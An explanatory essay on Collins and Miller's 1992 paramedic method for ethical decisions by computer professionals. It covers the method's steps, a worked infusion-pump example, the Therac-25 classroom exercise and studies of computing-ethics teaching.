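# Collins and Miller's "Paramedic Ethics for Computer Professionals"

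## Why Collins and Miller wrote a first-aid method for ethics

The paramedic method, named by comparison with medical first aid, is a step-by-step procedure for computer professionals who must soon settle an ethical dilemma at work and have no training in philosophy. W. Robert Collins and Keith W. Miller (1992) presented it in *Paramedic Ethics for Computer Professionals* as a quick and systematic way to organise the facts of such a dilemma, and tried it out on two realistic cases. The user lists everyone the decision affects, works out what those people owe one another and what they stand to gain or lose, and then chooses.

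The article appeared in the *Journal of Systems and Software*, volume 17, number 1 (January 1992), pages 23–38. Miller's list, *Keith Miller Book Contributions and Web Collections*, includes a revised version in the 1995 anthology *Computers, Ethics & Social Values*, edited by Deborah Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum. Some later citations of the original are wrong. Miller himself, writing with Loui in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (2007), calls it "A paramedic method for computing professionals" and gives the pages as 47–84. The computer science bibliography dblp has the correct title and pages in its contents list, *Journal of Systems and Software (JSS), Volume 17*.

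Miller came to ethics from software testing. He used mathematics to estimate how likely programs were to crash, but it could not answer a question he kept running into, "How good is good enough?", so he turned to philosophy, as University of Illinois Springfield's *Professor Keith Miller studies computer ethics and robots* (2010) recounts. Miller holds a first degree in education, a master's in mathematics and a 1983 doctorate in computer science. By 1988 he was in the computer science department of the College of William and Mary in Williamsburg, Virginia, according to the address on Miller (1988), *Integrating Computer Ethics into the Computer Science Curriculum*. Collins had written on real-time simulation and on maintaining Fortran programs, judging by the publications listed under *W. Robert Collins* in an online author index. In 1994 Miller's question became the title of another article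 Collins co-wrote, *How good is good enough?*, on the ethics of building and using software.

### Good will without the skill

Collins and Miller believed that most computer professionals want to do the right thing, accept moral responsibility for what they do, and know that their technical skills give them power over other people. But these professionals may not know how to get from a good intention to a reasonable decision. Collins and Miller treated this as a skill that people can learn and practise. The article is therefore of little use against people acting in bad faith. It is meant for engineers who already worry about a choice and do not know how to think it through before the deadline.

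Much of this power is easy to underrate because it lies in small technical choices. The philosopher James Moor had described such choices in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), an essay that became a standard starting point for the field. He compared a programmer to a house builder, who has to settle many matters that even detailed plans leave open. His example was SABRE, a flight reservation service that American Airlines promoted. It had a built-in bias and sometimes suggested an American Airlines flight when a better one was available, and a rival airline, Braniff, sued. Even without the deliberate bias, somebody had to make value judgments about whether to list airlines alphabetically, how many flights to show at once and how far past the requested time to search. Travel agents and passengers saw the resulting list but not the decisions behind it.

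Collins and Miller wrote their method so that a programmer can make an ethically significant decision during ordinary work, with no ethicist to consult and a manager waiting for the code.

### What the paramedic can and cannot do

Another philosopher, Terrell Ward Bynum, gave the fullest explanation of the medical comparison from those years in an address to the National Conference on Computing and Values in August 1991, a few months before the article came out. The address is in the conference volume, *Teaching Computer Ethics*, which Bynum, Maner and Fodor edited. Bynum divided computer ethics into levels. "Pop" computer ethics makes the public aware, mostly through news stories, that computers have social consequences. "Theoretical" computer ethics applies scholarly tools from philosophy, law or social science. He put "para" computer ethics between them and credited the term to Miller,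 the first person he had heard use it.

Bynum describes a paramedic as someone with some technical medical knowledge who can make a preliminary assessment and give first aid and basic help, but cannot do everything a physician does. Similarly, a "para" computer ethicist can recognise an ethical problem, compare it with others and suggest possible analyses without using the specialist's tools. Bynum thought that computer professionals and public policy makers needed this level of skill to do their jobs properly.

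Collins and Miller also wrote plainly that their method is "not a replacement for considered analysis by professional ethicists". They claimed only that it helps a professional see the facts of a case quickly and in good order. In one respect, they expected more of the user than Bynum did. Bynum's para-ethicist makes a first assessment and suggests analyses, whereas Collins and Miller wrote for people who have to decide. They carried both of their sample cases through to a conclusion, much as the people in those cases might have done.

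The comparison with paramedics makes the programmer's situation look a little better than it is. An ambulance crew stabilises a patient and hands him over to a hospital. Most software firms have no equivalent of the hospital, and a product that has shipped is hard to recall for further review. For many users, the method will provide the only ethical analysis a case gets, so its quality matters more than its modest name suggests.

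### Computer ethics at the start of the 1990s

When Collins and Miller wrote, computer ethics was a young field, and people in it still disagreed about what it was. Moor had defined it as the analysis of the nature and social impact of computer technology, and the formulation and justification of policies for using that technology ethically. His central idea was the "policy vacuum". Computers let people do new things for which there is often no rule, or only rules that fit badly. Stealing an office computer raises no special problem, since ordinary law and morals cover theft. Copying a program was different in 1985, because people disagreed about whether a program is an idea that nobody owns, an expression that copyright protects, or a process that someone might patent.

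For this reason Moor denied that one can usually apply an existing ethical theory mechanically. A conceptual muddle often lies behind the missing policy, and someone has to clear it up first. This is awkward for any quick procedure. If the hard part of a case is working out what kind of thing a program or a database is, listing the people involved and their interests may not address it.

Teachers had a more practical worry. In November 1990 the body that accredited American computer science degrees adopted a rule that programs must cover the social and ethical implications of computing, a subject in which few department staff had any training. In remarks that Bynum quoted in his address, Joseph Turner, who then headed the body, said that evaluators expected the equivalent of at least a few weeks of a normal course, and that an elective would not count because every graduate had to meet the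 requirement.

Miller had already proposed a way to fit ethics into the computer science degree. His 1988 article matched an ethical case study to each of the eight required courses in the 1978 standard curriculum. For each course, he picked a central technical concept, introduced a case in which it mattered, showed how an ethical question arose from it, and posed questions for discussion. He argued that students understand technical ideas better in their social setting, so adding ethics need not displace other material. Bynum admired the plan but doubted that it would spread, because in his experience computer science staff were reluctant to learn even "para" skills and preferred that someone else on campus teach a separate course. *Methods of integrating the study of ethics into the computer science curriculum* (Gotterbarn, Johnson and colleagues, 1990), a conference panel with Miller among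 the speakers, addressed the same question of how to fit ethics into the degree.

The January 1992 issue of the journal was part of the same effort. Summers and Markusen (1992), whose paper *Computers, Ethics, and Collective Violence* appeared in it, call it a special issue on ethics. Donald Gotterbarn, a leading advocate of professional ethics for software engineers, wrote the editorial, and ten other papers on ethics appeared alongside the one by Collins and Miller. The contents listed on dblp show how broad the subject had become. Eugene Spafford wrote on whether hacker break-ins are ethical, Göran Collste on medical expert systems and moral responsibility, and Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency in system design. Two papers dealt with codes of ethics. Michael McFarland's two-page "Broadening the basis for ethical analysis" directly followed the paramedic article.

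### Why a code of ethics may not settle a case

A computing professional unsure about an ethical question could reasonably start with the profession's own rules. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest scientific societies in computing, published codes of ethics in 1966 and 1972. In 1992 it adopted a new Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, with a guideline explaining each statement.

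Loui and Miller point out that a code of ethics can help newcomers learn their obligations, give a society grounds for expelling members, and let an engineer object to an unsafe practice with her profession's support. They describe three engineers on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, near San Francisco, who found dangerous faults in the automatic train control in the early 1970s. The engineers complained internally without success, then went to a member of the board, who passed their concerns to the newspapers. Their employer fired them. When they sued, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers told the court that engineering codes had required them to act for the safety of the public. The codes gave the engineers a justification but did not get them their jobs back, and general rules about public safety could not settle when they should stop complaining inside the organisation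 or whom they should approach next.

A harder problem arises when two rules in the same code conflict. Loui and Miller give the example of a professional who is asked about the technical details of a product her employer has not yet released. The 1992 ACM code requires her to be honest and trustworthy and also to honour confidentiality, and she cannot answer completely without breaching confidentiality. The guideline on confidentiality says that other imperatives, such as obeying the law, may take precedence, which helps if a court is asking but much less if a customer is. She can often avoid the conflict by saying openly that she may not discuss the matter, but not when her silence would itself mislead, for instance if the customer is about to buy the product believing it has a safety feature that she knows it lacks. In that case she has to weigh the two duties against each other.

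Summers and Markusen observed that terms in codes of ethics, such as "honorable" and "the public good", are open to several interpretations, and that many codes cover misconduct by individuals but omit the harmful policies of institutions. They also noted that having a code does not guarantee ethical behaviour, because new technology keeps creating situations that its drafters did not foresee.

Even a single principle can combine different kinds of moral reason. The first item in the ACM code includes both an obligation to protect fundamental human rights and the aim of minimising the negative consequences of computing systems. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, the reader needs some idea of why each matters, which is a question for ethical theory.

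### Three kinds of moral reasoning

The paramedic method draws on three traditions in ethics, but its user doesn't need to have studied any of them. Johnson and Miller's later textbook covers such theories in a chapter called *Ethics and Information Technology*, where the theories inform a decision without necessarily dictating it. A person starts with a gut feeling, connects it to a principle, tries the principle on other cases, and revises the feeling or the principle when they clash.

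Consequentialists judge acts right or wrong by their results. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, counts the good and harm done to everyone. Loui and Miller use unsolicited bulk e-mail as an example. Each message does its recipient very little harm, but if a million people each spend two seconds deleting it, the sender has used up more than 550 hours of other people's time, as well as storage space and some of their trust in e-mail. A utilitarian weighs that total against what the sender and the few interested customers gain. The approach is useful because it counts harms that are spread too thinly for any one victim to complain about. But it depends on forecasts, and it allows a large benefit to many people to outweigh a serious injury to a few.

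Deontologists hold that duties and rights require some acts and forbid others, whatever the results. A duty is something one party owes another. A right is a claim that a party holds, and one can often restate it as a duty on others. For example, a user's right to privacy is everyone else's duty not to pry. Suppose a hacker installs a program on a public computer to record what people type and steal their passwords, but the program doesn't work and nobody loses anything. Loui and Miller still hold the hacker morally responsible for attempting to invade the users' privacy, and a deontologist can explain why by pointing to the duty not to pry. A consequentialist can also condemn the attempt, but only by appealing to the harm that was likely when the hacker acted.

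Social contract theorists ask which rules people would agree to live under if the terms of the agreement were fair. To answer this, John Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance, behind which people judge an arrangement without knowing which position in it they will occupy. He described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which Collins and his co-authors cited in *How good is good enough?*. The idea resembles the Golden Rule, but instead of trading places with one person whom an act affects, people must be ready to occupy any of the places. If a company planned to secretly monitor which web pages its employees visit, someone who might turn out to be the owner, the network engineer or a clerk looking up a medical condition during lunch would probably reject the plan, but might well accept limited monitoring that the company announced beforehand. A utilitarian could reach a different answer if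 the monitoring stayed secret and prevented an expensive leak, while a deontologist would still object to the deception.

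## The procedure, step by step

The abstract of the 1992 article only outlines the method: Collins and Miller gather the data on their two sample cases, analyse it and reach conclusions. The full text is not freely available. A more detailed account of the steps appears in *Exercises for Therac-25*, a classroom exercise on ComputingCases.org about a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. *Exercises for Therac-25* cites the 1992 article, not the revised version of 1995, and describes its method as modified. The steps below therefore use the exercise's wording, and their order may also come from the exercise.

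The adapters openly acknowledge that they changed the procedure's purpose. Collins and Miller wrote it for evaluating a single decision, whereas the adapters wanted students to understand a whole system and everyone in it. This probably explains why some of their questions are about what has already happened. For instance, students work out how far each stakeholder's duties "were fulfilled or neglected" and who violated or protected each stakeholder's rights. Someone who still has a decision to make would need to reword these questions, asking which duties each option would fulfil. The adapters also refer students to the ImpactCS framework for help in finding stakeholders and ethical issues. That can't have been part of the original, because the ImpactCS project began in 1994.

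The adapted procedure has four phases: gather data, analyse the data, construct an alternative, and judge the alternative. The user completes the first two phases once and can repeat the last two for as many alternatives as seem worth the time.

### Stakeholders, duties and rights

The user begins by describing the situation and listing the stakeholders, then sets out the duties and rights they have towards one another. The adapters think this works best as a drawing of the stakeholders, with arrows to show who owes what to whom.

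Every duty in the drawing has a target, which may be the person who holds the duty. Rights are harder to draw because they can seem unattached to anyone in particular, so the adapters advise restating them as duties that others have. The user then has to decide who holds each duty, because that is where the arrow starts. For example, "Patients have a right to safe equipment" is easy to agree with, but it commits nobody to anything until someone writes down whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the tester must act on it.

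This is the deontological part of the method. It produces a map of obligations, on which some conflicts are visible before anyone has proposed a course of action. Loui and Miller say that a computing professional owes clients an honest and accurate report of all relevant findings, an employer loyalty, and the public protection from danger, so a drawing of the map would show all three obligations as arrows from the same person.

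Gotterbarn's *Ethical Decisions* describes the paramedic method as "algorithmic" and tied to a view of ethics based on rights and obligations. That description is fair for this phase, but it leaves out the utilitarian analysis that comes next.

### Opportunities and vulnerabilities

The user now goes back to the list of stakeholders and writes down the opportunities and vulnerabilities of each. This means noting whom the present arrangement helps and whom it harms, what each party gains, and what losses or dangers each faces.

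According to the adapters, this is the beginning of what Collins and Miller call a utilitarian analysis. A full utilitarian calculation would also give each entry a size and a probability, then add them up. The paramedic method produces only a list, in which a certain inconvenience and a remote chance of death take up one line each. The list is still useful because it stops the user from considering only the gains and losses of whoever is complaining the loudest.

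*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) recommends a similar double analysis for computer security researchers. For each possible decision, the researcher lists the benefits and harms to each stakeholder and the rights that the decision would support or violate. For a finer analysis, the researcher also does this separately for each asset, meaning each thing of value at stake. For example, a hospital cares about its patients' safety and its budget, and a decision can be good for one and bad for the other.

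The same paper advises decision-makers to do the analysis before they decide and to write down any personal interest in the result. This advice could also help users of the paramedic method, who are usually stakeholders themselves and fill in everyone else's entries as well as their own.

### Comparing, negotiating and ranking

Next, the user constructs a promising alternative, meaning a different set of actions for some important actor in the case. The user then judges how it would change each stakeholder's opportunities, vulnerabilities, duties and rights. The original almost certainly included some version of this step, since Gotterbarn reports that analysts using the Collins and Miller method consider alternative actions and their consequences.

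The user then imagines the stakeholders negotiating over whether to adopt the alternative. The adapters expect this to bring out disagreements about who gains and who is in danger. They add that "one interesting way to stage this negotiation" is to put the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. This step is based on social contract theory.

Collins and Miller's 1992 method probably included the negotiation in some form. Murray (2017), in *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*, says that the method combines elements of utilitarianism, deontology and social contract theory, and the negotiation is the only step in the adaptation that fits the last of these. The veil of ignorance is more doubtful. The adapters present it as an optional extra and don't say where they got it, and Murray doesn't mention it. Collins drew on Rawls in the 1994 article on software quality, but that shows only that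 he knew the idea two years later.

Finally, the user ranks the alternatives. The adapters point out that an alternative needn't be perfect, or even optimal, to be better than the others. This suits someone with a deadline, who can stop at the best option found so far and have a written record of why they chose it.

### An illustration: the infusion pump

The following example is invented. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Two days before a manufacturer is due to deliver new pumps to a hospital, a software tester finds a rare fault. If a nurse lowers the rate while an alarm is sounding, the pump occasionally continues at the old rate. A fix will take a month. The manufacturer could ship the pumps and say nothing, ship them with a written warning and a promise to fix the fault by a set date, or delay delivery, which would leave the hospital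 using its old, less reliable pumps.

The stakeholders are the tester, the manager, the hospital and the patients. The tester owes the manager loyalty and an honest fault report. She can't leave the whole matter to him, because Loui and Miller hold that an engineer who notices a dangerous flaw is responsible for calling attention to it, even if checking for it was not her job. The manager owes the hospital pumps that work as described, delivered on the agreed date. The hospital owes its patients safe treatment, but it can't protect them from a fault it doesn't know about.

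Miller's idea of "software informed consent", which Loui and Miller describe, supports the company's duty to be candid with the hospital. Under this idea, developers should explain the risks of their software in terms that customers understand, including how likely the known faults are and how likely it is that undiscovered faults remain.

The table below combines the duties with the opportunities and vulnerabilities.

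| Stakeholder | Ship silently | Ship with a warning and a dated fix | Delay for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Helps to hide a danger; shares the blame if it hurts someone | Keeps her duty of candour; may annoy the manager | Keeps her duty of candour; may get the blame for the delay |
| Manager | Meets the date; deceives the hospital | Meets the date; the hospital may refuse the pumps | Breaks the delivery promise; ships no known fault |
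| Hospital | Gets better pumps; cannot guard against the fault | Gets better pumps; can train its nurses, or refuse | Keeps its old pumps; has to change its plans |
| Patients | Face a small danger that nobody is watching for | Face a smaller danger, if nurses follow the warning | Avoid the new fault; spend another month on the old pumps |

On these facts, the warning is the best option. It's better than silence for the hospital and the patients, and unlike a delay, it keeps the delivery promise. The method has been useful here, especially if the manager began by thinking the only choice was whether to ship.

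Still, "a written warning and a dated fix" could mean many things. The warning could be a sentence deep in the manual or a bright label on every pump, and the table would put both in the same column. The date could be next month or next year. Gotterbarn criticizes the method in general because the analyst considers alternatives and their consequences but has no way to identify which elements of an alternative matter. Changing one element can produce a significantly different solution.

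### When duties and total benefit conflict

The case is harder if the hospital has a policy of refusing any pump with a known fault. Then a warning from the company will lead the hospital to send the new pumps back and use the old ones for another month.

Suppose also that the hospital gives 4,000 infusions a month, that the new pumps cause a dangerous overdose once in 100,000 infusions, and that the old ones do so once in 20,000. If the company ships silently, the expected number of overdoses that month is 4,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.04. If it gives the warning or delays, the expected number is 4,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.2. Shipping silently therefore prevents 0.16 overdoses on average, or about one for every six hospitals in the same position.

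A utilitarian could reply that the hospital might find out and stop trusting the company's safety notices, which could cause more deaths than the silence prevented. This may well be right in practice, but suppose the tester has allowed for it and silence still does the least harm. Her analysis of duties then favours telling the hospital, while her analysis of benefits favours keeping quiet. She must still rank the options, and the adapters give no rule for weighing a broken duty against 0.16 of an overdose. Neither Murray nor Gotterbarn reports such a rule in the original.

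The problem also arises outside this method. In *Occidental Engineering Case Study*, a teaching case about flaws found during software testing, McFarland asks how to weight our obligations when we cannot satisfy all of them. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* treats agreement between the two kinds of analysis as strengthening the argument, but the tester needs help because her analyses disagree.

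The tester lacks a rule for combining duties and benefits, but she could borrow one. Moor (1999), in *Just consequentialism and computing*, proposed judging policies by their consequences, but only within the constraints of justice. Murray sketched a procedure with a similar structure while adapting the paramedic method for artificial agents. The agent checks whether each action satisfies its obligations and accords with the Stoic virtues, then picks the passing action with the highest expected utility. Murray's algorithm is new and does not describe what Collins and Miller proposed.

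If she applies it to the pump, she rules out silence because it deceives the hospital, and delay because it breaks the delivery promise. The warning passes, but only on a lenient view of the manufacturer's duty to patients. If that duty forbids shipping any pump with a known and dangerous fault, the warning fails too, and there is nothing left to maximise. She then has to decide which duties matter most. Loui and Miller note that engineering codes put public safety first, which would normally settle the question, but it doesn't here because on these figures the dishonest option is also the safest.

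The steps of the paramedic method come in a fixed order, as in an algorithm, but two careful users can follow them all and still rank the options differently. Loui and Miller write that no method of this kind is a mechanical algorithm for reaching a conclusion, because professional issues of any complexity require "subtle and subjective judgments".

### Can negotiation settle the conflict?

The imagined negotiation does help the tester judge whether to stay silent. To let the hospital argue about whether the company should keep the fault secret, the tester has to imagine telling the hospital about it. Any option that depends on keeping a party ignorant does badly at this step, because it would fail once that party knew about it.

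The negotiation can also produce an option that wasn't on the list. Once the hospital's representative hears the figures, she may notice that her own policy is keeping patients on the more dangerous pumps. The tester could then propose that the company disclose the fault, share the figures and ask the hospital to make an exception. That would fulfil the duty of candour and keep most of the benefit of shipping. I think this is the best thing the step does, though it removes the conflict without weighing the competing considerations.

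If the hospital refuses to make an exception, the tester still faces her original problem. Collins and Miller don't say what counts as agreement, or what happens when one party refuses. The user also makes every party's arguments, and may give the manager better ones than she gives the patients simply because she talks to the manager every day.

The veil of ignorance is meant to deal with that kind of bias. As Santa Clara University's *Ethical Lenses* explains, Rawls was concerned with how to organise a whole society. Collins and Miller apply the idea to a single case and have each party imagine being randomly assigned one of the stakeholder roles.

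The choice someone in that position would make depends on how the lottery works. If she is equally likely to get each of the four roles, she has a one in four chance of being a patient. If she is equally likely to be any of the people involved, she is almost certain to be a patient, because there are thousands of patients and only one tester and one manager. In a lottery by role, adding the sales director to the list would give the patients' interests less weight.

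Her choice also depends on her attitude to risk. If she goes by averages, she is repeating the utilitarian calculation, and on the figures above she may well choose silence. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would judge each option by the worst position they might end up in. Here that is being a patient who gets an overdose. An overdose is equally bad whichever pump delivers it, so Rawls's rule doesn't distinguish between the options either.

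She might do better to ask whether she would want manufacturers to hide faults whenever they believe that hiding them is safer. She probably wouldn't, since she could no longer trust the documents that come with any pump, and the manufacturers would be judging their own case. This is a good argument against silence, but it replaces a question about one delivery with a question about a general policy, and the adapters don't tell the user to do that.

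### When a stakeholder is missing

All the later steps depend on the list that the user makes at the start. If the tester is thinking mainly about the contract, she might leave out the patients. In the original version of the case, the warning then looks almost perfect, because she has been honest, the manager has met the date, and the hospital knows what it is getting. The table doesn't show that the patients are in danger and haven't heard about it. Without them, delay loses its main advantage and seems to have only drawbacks. Even if the fault were common enough to make delay the right choice, the table would have no row showing why.

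If a stakeholder is left off the list, the negotiation won't correct the mistake, because only listed stakeholders take part, and people behind the veil of ignorance can be assigned only listed roles.

It is easy to leave out an affected group. The adapters' own website describes the radiation machine, and they warn students that the groups listed there don't include the patients, who were the victims of the accidents, and perhaps not "the public" either.

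The list for the infusion pump also has a gap, since it includes the hospital but not the nurses, whose interests are different. An administrator may be content with a written warning, but a nurse would have to remember it while an alarm was sounding and might be blamed if she forgot. She might ask the company to disable rate changes during alarms until the fix arrived, a fourth option that may be better than the other three. The list could be missing patients at other hospitals too. If those hospitals already use an earlier release with the same fault, their patients are in danger now, and none of the original options helps them.

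In another abstract, Gotterbarn describes software tools that the Software Engineering Ethics Research Institute developed to automate the paramedic method and one other procedure. Gotterbarn's reasons were that working through such a process by hand is tedious and error-prone, and that people may skip critical steps or leave out significant stakeholders. A form with fixed prompts can remind the tester to look for more stakeholders, but she still has to think of the nurses herself. Showing the list to someone who uses the pumps would probably help more, and she has time to do that even two days before delivery.

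## How teachers have used and changed the method

A programmer with a deadline will usually fill in the lists alone, with nobody to point out omissions such as the nurses. A class has more time and people, so it can divide the lists among groups, compare the results and revise them when new facts come in. The best-documented classroom version, the ComputingCases.org exercise *Analyzing Therac-25* outlined above, uses that time and those people to study how a whole system failed.

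### The Therac-25 exercise

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died. On earlier models, hardware safety devices prevented such doses. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which had faults. One fault appeared only when an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly, as experienced operators learned to do.

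No single decision explains these accidents, so the people who adapted the method kept its lists but removed the role of decision-maker. Students analyze five main parties: AECL, the hospitals, the operators, the patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

With all five parties on one drawing, the arrows can show how one party's duties depend on another's. For example, the operator owes the patient a safe treatment, and AECL owes the hospital a machine that does what its screen reports. The operator can't be sure of meeting her duty unless AECL has met its own. When students then record how far each party met its duties and who violated whose rights, they may well conclude that the patients were seriously wronged and that the operator, although she pressed the key, was not the one who wronged them.

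For the alternative scenario, the adapters suggest changing AECL's reporting procedures, its safety analysis, the FDA's procedures or the hospitals' treatment procedures. If a group proposed that AECL must tell every hospital about a suspected overdose within a week, hospitals could warn their operators, but false reports could damage AECL's reputation, and some patients would wait longer for treatment while hospitals checked their machines. The students representing these parties negotiate over the proposal, and the class ranks it against other reporting procedures. Since students rank only alternatives for the same set of actions, they can find the best way to report accidents without learning whether AECL should have put its effort into safety analysis instead.

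### When to release the accident reports

The adapters recommend teaching the procedure in one class, assigning the case and the exercise as homework, and discussing the conclusions in the next class. Students who already know the method can take relevant notes as they read. A teacher can also assign the reading first, but should then have the case available in class because students will have forgotten details. To save time, each group can take one stakeholder and present that stakeholder's duties and rights to the other groups.

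The adapters suggest withholding some information from students. A teacher can hold back the accident reports until students have finished their analysis, then introduce one or more accidents and ask whether their assessments change. A teacher can also give some students only the background and others more, or give the whole class the case in instalments during the term. The adapters expect these variations to produce different analyses, which should help students see why a comprehensive view of a case matters.

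Holding the reports back also limits hindsight, because students who already know that patients died can easily find neglected duties. A student who has read only the background is closer to the position of an AECL manager before the first accident. If she changes her mind after reading the reports, the teacher can ask whether she learned of a duty she had missed or only learned how things turned out. The variations also expose a weakness in the procedure, because a group with half the facts can complete every step without noticing that anything is missing.

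The principles of the ImpactCS framework, listed in *Consequences of Computing*, are also better suited to investigating a system than to making a quick decision. They include the claims that power relations are central to all social interaction and that designers need empirical data. The exercise takes two class meetings and some homework.

### Miller's later teaching

After revising the 1992 article for the 1995 anthology, Miller kept writing for students. He lists a 26-page chapter, "Making Decisions About Computers, Information and Society", in the 2004 edition of Schneider and Gersting's introductory textbook *An Invitation to Computer Science*. In 2017 he and Larson published "Action ethics for a software development class". Neither title mentions the paramedic method, and calling either work a revision of it would be a guess.

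In the textbook that Miller wrote with Deborah Johnson in 2009, the chapter outline of *Ethics and Information Technology* lists a "dialectic method" first, followed by utilitarianism, deontological theory, rights, virtue ethics and reasoning by analogy. None of the headings refers to paramedic ethics.

This doesn't show that Miller had abandoned the method. Johnson was the book's main author and had written its earlier editions without him, and students who have a whole term to study ethics have less need for a quick method. Miller still cited the 1992 article in 2007.

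### What students do differently in "Good Computing"

Chuck Huff and William Frey, who prepared material for ComputingCases.org, also worked on a longer procedure for a draft textbook, *Good Computing* (Huff, Frey and Cruz-Cruz, 2005). The textbook took students through four stages that resemble those of a software project: specifying the problem, generating solutions, testing them and implementing one. Some of its material comes from the website, but that doesn't make the procedure a version of the paramedic method.

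The *Good Computing* course differs most from the paramedic method at the start. Users of the paramedic method list the stakeholders from what they know or have read, while a team of students in the course spends a term studying a real client's computer system. The students interview the people who use it, after getting their informed consent, and look for what Huff and colleagues call "surprises", facts that the standard account of the system leaves out. A team that studied the infusion pump this way would almost certainly have met a nurse. Students also learn that interviews have limits. A clerk may be able to show how she enters data but not to write it down, and some office rules work only because nobody states them.

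According to St. Olaf College in Minnesota, where Huff taught the course, students work as consultants and give their clients a report that proposes solutions and analyzes whether they are feasible. The college's course page, *Ethical analysis* (2022), still directed students to the drafts.

The drafts also give more help in finding alternatives. Huff and colleagues tell students to look for a solution that combines the conflicting values before they consider a compromise. Their best example is *Gilbane Gold*, a training film about an engineer who apparently must either report his company's water pollution or help hide it. Huff and colleagues say that they and other teachers accepted this dilemma for years, until Michael Pritchard and Mark Holtzapple published several technical fixes that cost less than the one proposed in the film. A student who only ranked the original options would not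 have found these fixes.

Students then apply a set of tests to each serious option. In one case, a roommate offers a student a copy of the next day's exam, which classmates stole from the professor's computer.

- **Harm:** you compare the good and bad results of looking at the exam with those of the alternatives. For each result you note how severe it is, how likely it is and who bears it. Getting caught, for instance, is serious but fairly unlikely.
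- **Public identification:** you ask whether an exemplary computing professional would do this, and whether you would want others to judge you by it. Worrying only about being caught is a misuse of the test, because that risk already counts as a harm.
- **Reversibility:** you change places with the professor, and with classmates who haven't seen the exam, and ask whether you would still accept the action.
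- **Code of ethics:** you compare the action with the standards of your profession.

A feasibility test follows at the implementation stage. It covers time, money, law, the personalities involved and the social setting.

The harm test adds the sizes and probabilities that the paramedic lists lack, and public identification brings in virtue ethics, which judges character. Huff and colleagues tell beginners to keep to one decision-maker, because people who switch between decision-makers tend to speculate about others' motives and avoid the hard part of their own choice. The Therac-25 exercise, however, requires students to switch constantly.

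More tests do not solve the problem of weighing one kind of reason against another. Huff and colleagues suggest counting an option's unfairness twice, as a harm and again as an injustice, so that it isn't lost in the total, but they don't explain why double is the right weight. They also admit that considering every consequence takes too long in everyday life, and expect most decisions to come from good habits that the tests help to form. A tester with two days left would do better with the paramedic lists, or with the harm test alone.

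Other teachers have concentrated on the negotiation. *Case Study Based Pedagogical Intervention for Teaching Software Engineering Ethics*, by Johri and Hingle, describes role-plays in which groups of five to seven students discuss a case, each with an assigned part. In the case about the Boeing 737 Max crashes, the parts include a software engineer, a Boeing representative and a lawyer for the families. Before the discussion, students write down what they would recommend in their role. Afterwards they report whether everyone agreed to the result and whether one person had more influence than the rest. Assigning the parts to different students partly solves a problem with the imagined negotiation, in which one person argues for every party, though a shy student may still represent the families badly. Johri and Hingle analysed the written work of 39 students in one class and found that the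 students could identify a range of ethical issues and discuss trade-offs. All 39 took part in the role-plays, so the study can't show how well they would have done after an ordinary discussion.

### What is known about results

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the paramedic method with students or working programmers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other ways of teaching computing ethics.

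Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, studied a one-semester undergraduate course that 132 students took in spring 2023. It combined ethical theories, cases of harm from technology, role-plays and readings on why organisations fail to act. At the end, 67 of its students and 315 others at the same university each read four scenarios about developing a product such as facial recognition software. The first two scenarios did not mention any ethical concern, and the last two did. These were some of the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more of the quality:

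| Measure | Course students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness that the situation raises moral issues | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| Reliance on deliberation | 5.82 | 5.43 |
| Reliance on intuition | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| Intention to seek more information | 6.13 | 5.72 |
| Intention to seek diverse perspectives | 5.92 | 5.51 |
| Weight given to society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |
| Weight given to the organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |

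All these differences were statistically significant, and a teacher of the paramedic method would hope for them, because someone who wants to hear diverse perspectives is more likely to think of the nurse. But the course students also found the consequences of their decisions less predictable and the openly ethical scenarios harder to decide, and they were no more confident than the others. This uncertainty may be a healthy response to a complicated system, but it could also cause more delay for someone with a deadline.

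The design can't show that the course caused the differences. Foster-Hanson and colleagues planned to survey students before and after the course, but only 33 course students completed both surveys, so they compared the two groups at the end. Students who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to take the course and to join the study, since both were voluntary. The available early surveys showed few differences between the groups, which is mildly reassuring.

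A more serious problem for a method like this one is that judging a known harm is a different skill from foreseeing one, as Foster-Hanson and colleagues point out. They report no significant difference in moral awareness between the groups on scenarios that left the ethical concern unstated, and suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect one. The result is hard to interpret because the difference between the groups was not significantly larger on the other scenarios. Still, the study gives no firm evidence that the course helped students notice problems nobody had pointed out, and a programmer who doesn't notice a problem won't start the paramedic method.

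The study measured what students said they would do. Foster-Hanson and colleagues ask whether students would keep to these priorities as "employees with bills to pay", but have no data on it. They also can't tell which part of the course mattered, so the results don't show what a short list of steps would achieve without the theories and role-plays.

Wiese and Magana (2024), in *Applied Ethics via Encouraging Intuitive Reflection and Deliberate Discourse*, tested a seven-step activity that filled one class and was closer to the paramedic method in length and form. Students read about Alaina, a developer at a struggling property firm, who discovers just before release that her product favours rich buyers and disadvantages poor areas. They immediately wrote down whether she should release it or fix it first. Then they examined their feelings, listed the facts and the people affected, and discussed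 the case in small groups and as a class. They also heard expert opinions and saw some relevant code before defending their final choice in writing.

Of the 70 students in the sample, 53 said discussion had not changed their minds and 14 said it had. Among those who mainly valued hearing other perspectives, 54 per cent changed their minds, but none of those who mainly valued getting better at arguing their position did. Wiese and Magana conclude that students use reasoning to defend a judgment they have already made.

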